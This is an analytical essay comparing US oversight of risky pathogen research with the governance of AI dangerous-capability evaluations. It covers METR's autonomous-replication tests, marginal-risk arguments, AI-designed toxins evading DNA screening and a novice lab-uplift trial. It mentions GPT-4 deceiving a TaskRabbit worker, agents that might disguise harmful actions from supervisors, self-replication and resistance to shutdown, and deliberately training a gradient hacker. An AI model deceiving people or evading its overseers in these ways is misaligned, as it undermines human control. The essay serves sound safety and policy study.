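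In May 2024 the White House announced that it would combine the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the change would bring more experiments under special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government still wouldn't tell the public much about the research it evaluated.

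A year later President Trump ordered OSTP to replace that policy and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH did so in June 2025. By that September, the deadlines for new rules had passed and none had been issued, according to Reason (2025). Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026).

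The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. The outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- helping it to defeat immunity or a vaccine;
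- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or transmissible;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The 2017 framework had almost the same list, but reviewers were meant to use it to decide when to take "extra care". The items on it are now grounds for refusing funding. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented this as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

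Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes goes to a new independent review body, which must make sure the research stays outside the ban. Reviewers therefore now mainly ask whether a project falls into a forbidden category, rather than whether its benefits justify the risk. But under a footnote in the policy, they must also weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, and they still have no numbers for either.

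Agencies had until 18 October to set up the body and until 17 November to issue guidance. In early December, ASPR said only that a federally funded research centre would administer the body and that details would follow. The suspension that began in 2025 lasts until both the guidance and the reviews are in place.

### Objections, and how far the new policy meets them

GAO's main criticism of P3CO was that HHS could review only the research that a funding agency chose to refer. The referral criteria used the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which one official could read as more likely than not and another as certain. NIH officials replied that the criteria were clear, though NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. The small number of referrals is also hard to interpret, because NIAID let applicants change or drop the dangerous part of a proposal before it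 went to HHS. When they did, the system had worked, but the proposal was not counted as a referral.

The 2026 policy better defines which cases need review. Experts must see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a listed outcome, not just a technical possibility. But the policy doesn't define the "substantial risk" that separates banned work from work that the body may approve. This boundary now matters more, because a researcher who misjudges it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

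The secrecy of the reviews was harder to defend. HHS would not name the reviewers or describe their qualifications, and it did not explain publicly how they applied the criteria. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that confidentiality protected both frank discussion and applicants' ideas. These are good reasons to withhold some names and details, but not to withhold the group's areas of expertise or a general account of its reasoning, which GAO recommended publishing. The new policy requires the review body to disclose its members' names and report its recommendations every year. This goes further than GAO asked and may make recruitment difficult.

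Critics also objected that an agency with an interest in a project decided whether to refer and fund it. HHS officials explained that only the funding agency had the authority to award money and set conditions. NIAID did attach the reviewers' recommended conditions to both bird flu grants, but two grants are weak evidence of how it would have acted in a serious disagreement. Members of the new body must have no conflicts of interest, and each year the body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that their work raises no concern. Its verdict is still a recommendation to the funder, although the funder may no longer pay for banned work.

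Privately funded research remains the largest gap. HHS oversees it only when it involves pathogens or toxins on a federal control list, and White House officials could not tell GAO how much enhanced-pathogen research was privately funded. The 2017 rules were based on the assumption that the federal government funded most of this research. The 2026 policy requires universities and companies that receive federal life-science grants to report dangerous work funded from other sources, but wholly private laboratories do not have to report theirs. Extending the ban to everyone would take an act of Congress.

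Some people have the opposite worry, that reviews stop useful research. The two bird flu projects waited about five years after the pause for their funding to be released. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that ending some of the research in the new policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who has long advocated stricter rules, said that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The suspended tuberculosis projects support the worry about lost research, since the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

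The government responds that the policy allows the development of essential medical products, and that urgent projects can get a review within 30 days. The harm from a delay depends on what the research would have produced, which experts disagree about. Auditors interviewed eight specialists for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Four thought that gain-of-function research of concern had helped produce vaccines or treatments, and four did not. Seven agreed that it could be dangerous, but only one attributed a specific disaster to it, the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin remains in dispute.

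### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators could adopt several parts of this system with little change. They could ask whether a safer test would answer the question, and give the decision to people with no stake in the result. They could also copy the 2026 policy's rule that researchers who find their work may have entered the banned category must stop immediately and inform the funder within 24 hours.

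Copying the lists and levels would be much harder. A virologist who orders a strain of H5N1 knows what it is and what kind of laboratory it requires. Even for viruses, lists leave gaps. In 2021 the CDC put certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses on the federal control list, but the listing didn't cover a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains that Boston University researchers made the following year. The CDC kept the ordinary COVID-19 virus off the list because the paperwork and restrictions would have slowed testing and treatment during the pandemic.

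A new AI model has no species name that a reviewer can use to look up its hazard level. Its developers can guess how dangerous it is from its size, its training data and the results of earlier models, but they run a dangerous-capability evaluation because the guess isn't good enough. The reviewer therefore has to choose the containment for the evaluation before anyone knows how much the model needs. Any scheme of AI hazard levels faces this problem.

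NIH faced a version of this problem with a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance for research on bat coronaviruses. Officials decided that P3CO did not apply, partly because nobody had shown that the newly found viruses could infect humans. The same reasoning would exempt every untested AI model from review. After the researchers reported making hybrid viruses, NIH added a second safeguard by requiring them to stop work on any that grew more than a set amount. For AI, it would be safer to assume that a new model is dangerous, test it first in strict isolation, and relax the restrictions only if the results justify it.

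Refusing permission also has different effects for AI than for pathogens. If nobody makes a more transmissible flu virus, none can escape from the laboratory, but an AI model that nobody tests still exists, and its developer may release it. A ban like the one of 2026 could make sense for experiments that train a model to be more dangerous, but banning tests of a finished model would leave the danger in place and deprive people of a warning.

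Federal grants, the government's main means of control, also give it less power over AI research. American reviewers have power over virologists because most virologists need these grants. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a system that worked only through grants would miss most of the important experiments.

*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) makes better use of the biologists' experience by borrowing their list of feared outcomes, which does not depend on knowing the organism. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague and too narrow. They want evaluators to ask, before release, whether it would make it substantially easier or faster to do work that could cause a pandemic in people, animals or plants, whatever the user intended.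 They also consider which of the obstacles that the US National Academies identified in 2018 might be lowered by AI. One is "booting", or getting a live virus from a synthetic genome, where a language model might help a scientist find out why a procedure had failed. This tells evaluators what to test for, but they still have to run the tests to learn which models can help in these ways.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting around that problem by classifying the training data, which people can inspect before a model exists. It sets out five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), which do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels despite the similar name.

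| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing in the levels below; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment |
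| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential human pandemic viruses more transmissible, virulent or able to evade immunity than natural strains |

Data at BDL-0 would stay open to everyone, and the controls would tighten with each level. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their code to a secure computing facility and receive only checked results. They could not export the weights of a model trained there on highly hazardous material. Officials would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, which would avoid the trouble the CDC had with its list.

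There is some evidence that withholding data works. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, did poorly on tasks involving human viruses when its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Further training on human viruses made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity, so the protection is fragile if the missing data are easy to find. Pannu and colleagues describe an earlier genomic model whose developers had left out similar viruses, but other scientists trained it on them within a few weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore focus on newly created data that are not yet generally available.

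They also admit that the levels might be wrong. The scheme assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does to learn the most dangerous skills, yet some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viral variants will fare. If that approach keeps improving, data at the lower levels could produce abilities that the scheme associates with the higher ones, and evaluators would again have to test the finished model for those abilities. Data levels would probably help even less with hacking, because a model can learn to attack software from much of the same code and documentation that teach it to write and repair programs.

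## METR's oversight committee and its test of acceptable risk

When AI evaluators began testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities in 2023, they had no equivalent of the American review of pathogen research. ARC Evals, a small team, wrote its own rule for how much risk its experiments could impose on the public and appointed a committee to hold it to that rule. The team was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, until December 2023, when it became independent and took the name METR.

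### What the 2023 tests looked for

ARC Evals tested for "autonomous replication", a model's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. If such a system also resisted shutdown and had harmful goals, ARC Evals thought it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage. Showing that a model couldn't replicate was therefore a simple way to argue that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

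The evaluators repeatedly asked the model for its next action. It could run code on a remote server, control a browser and write out its reasoning. One task was to install an open-source language model on the server. If an action was safe and legal, the evaluators carried it out and gave the model the result. If it could do real harm, they made up a plausible result instead. When the model tried to email a target, for example, the message went to a researcher, who replied in the target's place.

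*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reports that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude completed only the easiest tasks in a set of 12. The paper warned that this did not rule out that the next generation of models could replicate themselves, and that fine-tuning might make even the existing models much more competent. ARC Evals had not yet fine-tuned the models to fix their weaknesses, which made its tests safer but less informative.

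A person supervised every run and was instructed to stop it if the agent was about to interact with someone who had not consented, or do anything unethical or illegal. Supervisors approved every web browsing step, but sometimes let the agent take several other routine steps without approving each one. According to ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*, these rules did not cover the separate experiment in which GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a TaskRabbit worker.

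An agent that understood its situation might disguise a harmful action so that the supervisor let it through. ARC Evals considered this risk and said its tests strongly indicated that the agents weren't capable of it. That was convincing in 2023, when the agents were failing at much simpler things. But the same reasoning can't show that the first test of a much stronger model is safe, because the evidence that supervision is good enough would have to come from that test.

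### The danger of describing a test

ARC Evals had evidence that its work could speed up the development of AI agents. Toran Bruce Richards told the team that a description of its GPT-4 tests had inspired him to write Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model pursue a goal by itself. ARC Evals thought somebody would soon have built something similar anyway, and pointed out that LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, had appeared independently before the team published anything. This is a reasonable estimate of the risk the team added, although it was judging its own influence.

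The team left complete transcripts and a more detailed account of what the agents did well and badly out of its 2023 paper. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall. Paul Christiano, ARC's chief executive, had argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that the benefit of knowing what agents can do outweighs the extra investment such knowledge may attract. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, and the team deferred to them for the time being. It offered other safety researchers a way to request the missing material, an option the virologists did not have in 2012.

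### The rule and the committee

ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, an undated statement from before the change of name, sets three conditions for the group's activities:

- They must not impose unreasonable risk on society.
- Their risks must be "small compared to risks imposed by AI developers themselves".
- They must bring commensurate benefits.

An experiment has to meet all three conditions, so it isn't enough for a test to be less dangerous than what OpenAI is doing. But ARC Evals put no number on "unreasonable", "small" or "commensurate". It also didn't say which activity's risks to compare the experiment with. Comparing it with the release of the model under test, the training of its successor or the work of the whole industry would allow very different levels of risk.

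The rule also omits a condition that American health officials had applied to pathogen research since 2017: that no safer method would answer the same question. A committee could treat a needless risk as unreasonable, but the rule would have been better if it had required the comparison. In practice, ARC Evals looked for safer methods, as when it sent phishing emails to its own researchers.

The committee was to advise on the decisions and activities with the most potential for catastrophe. Its advice was not binding on ARC Evals, but members could criticise the organisation publicly if they thought it was failing in its responsibility. The team had wanted people who were not too invested in its project. This was sensible, because researchers tend to underestimate the dangers of work they are attached to, and those who worry least about an experiment are the most likely to run it.

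Public criticism can hurt an evaluator because its influence depends on its reputation for care. But committee members have to hear about an experiment before it starts, and the statement gave them no right to see proposals or delay a test while they considered it. GAO's auditors found the same weakness in the pathogen reviews, where officials saw only what the funding agency sent them. Members who learned about an unreleased model might also have found it hard to explain their objections without revealing a company's secrets.

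Web searches turn up no names of committee members, no public statement by the committee and no notice that it closed. Neither the general description of METR on its website nor any title in its list of updates from June 2023 to November 2026 mentions the committee. It may have given useful advice in private or done very little, but there is no public evidence that it ever changed an experiment.

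METR has since done other work, including a review of OpenAI's worst-case training and work on the incidents of 2026. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and takes no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. These rules help keep its assessments of companies accurate, but they don't address whether its own experiments endanger outsiders. METR also has to protect what it learns. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

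### Why a careful test may add little

ARC's defenders argued in 2023 that a few supervised runs of GPT-4 added little danger if the company was going to release it to millions of people afterward, whatever the evaluators did. They thought underestimating models put the world in much more danger than an accident during a test would.

Fouchier had compared his ferret experiments with natural pandemics in much the same way. The argument is stronger for AI evaluators, because they can give their results to the company that is creating the larger risk. Let *R* be the chance that a release causes some catastrophe, *t* the chance that the test causes an equally bad one, and *q* the fraction of *R* that the test can be expected to remove by changing the company's decisions. The test lowers the total risk if

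t < q × R

Suppose *R* is 1 in 1,000 and *t* is 1 in a million. The test is then worth its risk if it removes more than 0.1% of the danger of the release. If it removes 1%, it prevents ten times as much risk as it adds. "Small compared to" the developer's risk should therefore mean smaller than the amount of that risk the test is likely to remove.

If the company ignores the result and nobody else acts on it, *q* is zero, and even a tiny risk is too much. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, objects that evaluation groups all assume somebody will stop the development or release of dangerous systems. METR can reply that it prototyped a way for developers to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. So test results affect some decisions, but a voluntary policy works only if the company is willing to follow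 it when a release is at stake.

### How the allowance can grow

A limit set as a fraction of developers' risk rises when developers become more careless. Suppose evaluators may add 1% to the developers' risk. If developers have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, evaluators may add a risk of 1 in 10 million. If the developers' chance rises to 1 in 100, evaluators may add 1 in 10,000, a thousand times as much.

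*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since the same percentage rise means far more extra deaths from heart attacks, which are common, than from shark attacks, which are rare. The paper also warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* imagines a badly run pathogen laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding out that another laboratory is just as bad would not make the first one acceptable.

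A reply to that post shows how a large danger can look small by comparison. In its example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe enough by then. The first to build one determines the outcome. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and the third raises it to 89.28%. The third developer thus adds 2.88 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, which many people would call small because it is only a thirtieth of the existing risk.

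Evaluators can answer that they should accept more risk when developers are more dangerous, because there is more harm to prevent. The inequality above supports this as long as *q* stays the same. But a developer that has become reckless is less likely to act on a bad result, so *q* may fall as *R* rises. ARC Evals' first condition could have capped the risk evaluators could accept, if the group had said how much risk was unreasonable regardless of what developers were doing.

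Some companies now use similar comparisons to decide on releases, where they have more to gain from a lenient judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Google DeepMind for allowing itself to justify a release on the grounds that the release adds little risk relative to competitors. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, some companies may weaken their protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. This leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. Accidents such as bad medical advice probably increase with the number of users, whatever the rival has done.

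Another objection is that evaluators may test a different model from the one the company will release. Elicitation can give a model abilities that the public version lacks, and then the experiment's danger shouldn't be compared with the danger of the release. METR (2024) recommended a safety margin because later improvements might unlock dangerous capabilities that a first test had missed. Those improvements could come from the developer or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly any who had stolen the weights.

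Evaluators can reply that if outsiders will soon make these improvements anyway, a careful evaluator who makes them first adds little risk. This argument works best for a model whose weights anyone can download, and is much weaker for one that its developer guards closely, because the evaluators may then create the only dangerous version in existence. Before a model is released, outsiders don't have it, so evaluators can't yet count what outsiders might do with it as part of the existing risk.

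Small additions of risk also accumulate. If evaluators run 100 tests in a year and each adds 1% of the developers' original risk, the total doubles. If each test instead adds 1% of the current risk, the total grows to 2.7 times the original. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline for new ones could make the overall risk grow exponentially. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that people may not notice the growth while the baseline keeps moving.

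*Marginal risk is BS* acknowledges in a footnote that adding up developers' risks can exaggerate the total. Developers use similar technology, so their risks are not independent, and a second catastrophe adds little harm if the first has already killed everyone. But these points matter little when the dangers are small and separate, such as break-ins by test agents at different organisations, because the expected harm does add up. Evaluators could therefore set a fixed limit on the total risk from a year's tests. They could also measure risk against what *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, which does not rise with each new model.

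### Does AI have its own gain-of-function research?

People on AI safety forums were meanwhile asking whether any of this work resembled gain-of-function research. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* proposed using the term for giving AI systems abilities "that no sane person wants", such as knowing whether they are being tested or used for real. The author imagined a set of abilities that would let a model disempower humanity. Researchers might have to build some of these abilities to check whether a detector could spot a model acquiring them.

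One reply pointed out that biologists don't use the term for every new function. Making a bacterium produce insulin doesn't count in the debate over dangerous research, and the AI equivalent of that research would be training a model on a specific dangerous task, such as finding unknown security flaws. Another commenter thought that all technology gives matter new functions, so only the danger of the function is relevant. Both replies are more useful than the original definition, since a model's ability to recognise a test might be harmless in one system and serious in another.

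*Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?* considers deliberately training a "gradient hacker", a model component that manipulates its own training. Doing so might show how large a model has to be before one can appear, and a concrete figure could help people argue for regulation. But anyone who obtained the component could insert it into a harmless model. The author, who was thinking aloud and did not endorse the idea, doubted that this could happen by accident, because somebody would have to transplant the weights on purpose. That is plausible for a component stored in a file, but an agent with tools and an internet connection can do damage that nobody intended.

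Many experiments on unwanted behaviour carry no such danger. For example, researchers can train a weak model to outwit an even weaker overseer and learn how the behaviour develops without making any system more able to harm people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that research that increases a system's destructive abilities may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of information.

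ARC Evals' comparison with developers works best when the developer has already built the model and is about to release it. If researchers train a model to be more dangerous than any that a developer or an attacker would otherwise produce, they create a new risk, and other people's recklessness doesn't justify calling that risk small.

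## AI-designed toxins and laboratory trials with novices

Between 2022 and 2026, three groups of researchers published tests of how much AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. None made anything dangerous in a laboratory, but they differed in how much they had considered the risks before they began. Researchers at a small drug company first thought about misuse when a conference asked them to, and within a few hours of starting their experiment they had a file of 40,000 potentially toxic molecules. A team led by Microsoft ran its experiment only on computers, then spent far longer deciding what to publish than doing the research. A trial with 153 laboratory novices had an ethics board's approval from the start, but under US rules such boards should not consider what other people might later do with the findings.

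### Toxic molecules for a conference

A Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the company's researchers used one of its drug-discovery models to design toxic molecules. Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that the model produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic.

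Urbina and colleagues admitted that they had never considered misuse before the invitation. They associated such worries with people who handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, while they themselves worked mostly on computers. They mention no outside review of the experiment in their article.

The toxicity of the 40,000 molecules was only predicted, and the team neither made any of them nor looked into how someone could, so the figure makes the danger sound greater than it was. But a reviewer might have asked why the team needed so many, since a few dozen would have made the same point to the conference. Steering the model towards a harmless property that drug designers normally avoid would have made most of that point without producing a dangerous list.

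The researchers left the structures of the new molecules out of their article. They pointed out that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They also recommended that developers offer such models through an online service that controls how people use them, and share code and data only on request. This advice was good but would have been more useful before the experiment, when they could still have chosen a safer design.

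### Repairing the DNA screens before revealing the flaw

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He wanted to know whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that companies that make DNA to order would not recognise it. These companies check the customer and the requested sequence, and their software mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. A redesigned protein might have a sequence different enough to escape detection and still be toxic.

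Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of versions of one toxin on a computer. They asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them with their software. The software did not detect them, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. A White House biosecurity official called this the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer-security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

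The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* two years later. It covered 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins), the team said on a Microsoft Research podcast. The researchers created more than 70,000 sequences and had none manufactured, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

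Keeping the work on the computer was a strong safeguard because it didn't depend on how good the designs were. Tessa Alexanian, another member of the team, pointed out that no biological threat can do harm until somebody physically produces it. Fouchier's ferret experiments, by contrast, were safe only as long as the cabinets, vaccines and quarantine worked.

The disadvantage was that nobody knew whether the redesigned proteins would be toxic. Making and testing them would have answered that question, but it would have added risk, and the answer would hardly have changed what the screening companies should do. They could update their software fairly cheaply, and it made sense to do so whether most of the designs worked or only a few.

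The team then had to warn the people who could fix the flaw without telling people who might exploit it. Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN, a company that makes screening software, asked his colleagues, "Who can we safely tell?" They followed the computer-security practice of keeping a flaw confidential until a fix is ready. They also decided that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. That is a reasonable way to judge how much a warning would reveal to someone, but it doesn't show that the person is trustworthy.

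Wittmann said on the podcast that the major screening platforms had fixed the original flaw within a week or two. The team then tested the fixes against the larger set of proteins. Around July 2024, before the flaw became public, the team told the other members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of DNA suppliers, about it and where to get the updated software.

Before the repairs, one screening program had flagged only about 23% of the redesigned sequences. Afterwards, average detection rose to 72%, eWeek reported. For the most dangerous sequences alone, the repaired programs caught 97%, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering publication. Many of the redesigned proteins probably wouldn't work, so the team cared most about catching those that seemed likeliest to keep their function. About 3% of potentially dangerous sequences still got through, according to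 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

The 97% figure is only as reliable as the computer predictions of which sequences were most dangerous. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) checked such predictions in the laboratory, using safe proteins as stand-ins rather than making the toxins. The redesigned proteins had predicted structures similar to the originals but did not necessarily keep their activity. The researchers concluded that the AI tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped detection. The flaw was therefore less dangerous than the first results had suggested.

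The conclusion applies only to the tools tested. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another author of the *Science* study, wanted it repeated every six months because the design tools it used were already two years old. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports that four repaired programs were all effective in a further test, two of them only after upgrades. According to an expert response published by the Science Media Centre, predicting which entirely new proteins are dangerous will be harder, because software can't compare them with a known threat.

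### Who may see the data

Wittmann recalled that the team wrote its paper within a month and expanded it within two months, then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to include. Some of the government agencies and biosecurity organisations it consulted wanted full transparency so that people could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. When the team submitted a version without the sensitive details, *Science*'s peer reviewers asked for some of them.

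In 2012 there had been no channel for sharing the redacted details of the bird flu papers, but this time the researchers set one up. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the process. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive material. Scientists who want it must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides who gets access. Approved scientists must sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything.

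The material falls into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screens caught, and the software. Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said the authors had asked whether publishing the data would change the risk at all. They compared having the finished sequences with having to set up the whole process from openly available tools. Unlike the argument in *SciHazard*, this comparison includes the work a finished collection would save an attacker.

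The comparison also let the authors publish a good deal of information in *Science* that they had left out of a December 2024 preprint. Alexanian said some readers had found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained data.

The arrangement includes safeguards against permanent secrecy. Rejected applicants receive the committee's reasons and can reply. IBBIS can release material once the danger subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft has paid for an endowment to keep the system running. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article published in *Science* in February 2026, similarly proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reassessing the restrictions.

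Still, IBBIS isn't a fully independent gatekeeper, because its technical lead co-wrote the study and other scientists may want the data to challenge that study. Applying is easier with an affiliation to a well-known institution, which could disadvantage researchers elsewhere, although applicants can explain why they lack one. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, recommends balancing security against fair access for this reason. There is also no agreed standard for which information to restrict. Diggans said in a discussion reported by the National Academies that scientists need more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard, meaning information that could help somebody do harm.

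### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether chatbots could help beginners do practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

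The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three represent the core work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave the participants goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

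All the biological materials were harmless stand-ins. The virus and the bacteria could not cause disease, and the cells had tested negative for human pathogens. The researchers also kept the tasks biologically separate, so participants practised individual skills without combining them into one continuous process. These choices limited the danger regardless of what the participants did or how much the AI helped them.

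The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The researchers sized the trial on the assumption that AI would roughly double that number. Specialists and experienced forecasters also expected a large effect.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

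Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks, a difference far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. On most individual tasks, the AI group did somewhat better. For example, 68.8% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

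The AI models helped with written procedures but often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them without contamination.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), however, reports that in tests on a computer, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. The Active Site trial gives companies reason to doubt that models, at least those of mid-2025, would help an amateur in the laboratory as much as that result alone might suggest.

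But the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference, because so few people completed the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should not treat such a result as evidence of safety, and should instead decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying and then show that the real effect is smaller. One threshold the paper suggests is a fivefold improvement. The Active Site trial does rule that out for its own tasks, since the plausible range for completing the core sequence also ends at about 2.6.

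Whether a smaller improvement is acceptable depends on how many people try and how much harm each could do. Suppose 1,000 people attempt something dangerous and 10 would succeed without AI. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, 4 more people succeed, and if it makes success 2.6 times as likely, 16 more do. Neither increase is small if each success could start a pandemic.

### What harmless stand-ins leave out

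Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so these trials need substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a substitute doesn't always predict performance on the real task. They propose first checking whether the substitute predicts performance on other, similar tasks, and suggest it should explain at least a quarter of the variation. The figure was 66% for ferrets as stand-ins for people in flu research.

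Laboratory trials with novices can overstate or understate the danger, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out. A trial can overstate it if the tasks are too simple or participants get equipment that a malicious group would struggle to obtain, and can understate it because real attackers may have more time and determination. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, but it forbade participants to study outside their sessions. About 40% of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work, though someone more experienced with AI might have done so routinely.

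Because of this uncertainty, some people argue that dangerous-capability evaluations should be much harder. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may still be unable to help with a real weapon, because the test left out many obstacles. A company can then dismiss the result and move on to a slightly harder test, and repeat this with each new model. It would be better to agree in advance on a test so realistic that a pass would justify expensive precautions. For example, novices could receive a budget and have to find the equipment, set up the work and produce a harmless virus.

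The argument is right about what a pass would show, but the Active Site trial suggests that almost everyone may fail the harder test. If only 1% of people succeeded without AI and 2% with it, researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, by the method Active Site used to plan its trial. They could get more information from fewer people by recording how far each person progressed, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps.

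A more realistic test is also more dangerous. Active Site could keep its tasks separate because it was measuring individual skills. A test of the whole process would have to combine the tasks, and participants would leave knowing how to do more of the process. A small, vetted team could carry out the most sensitive steps instead of the novices, which would make the test safer but also remove some of the realism that justified it.

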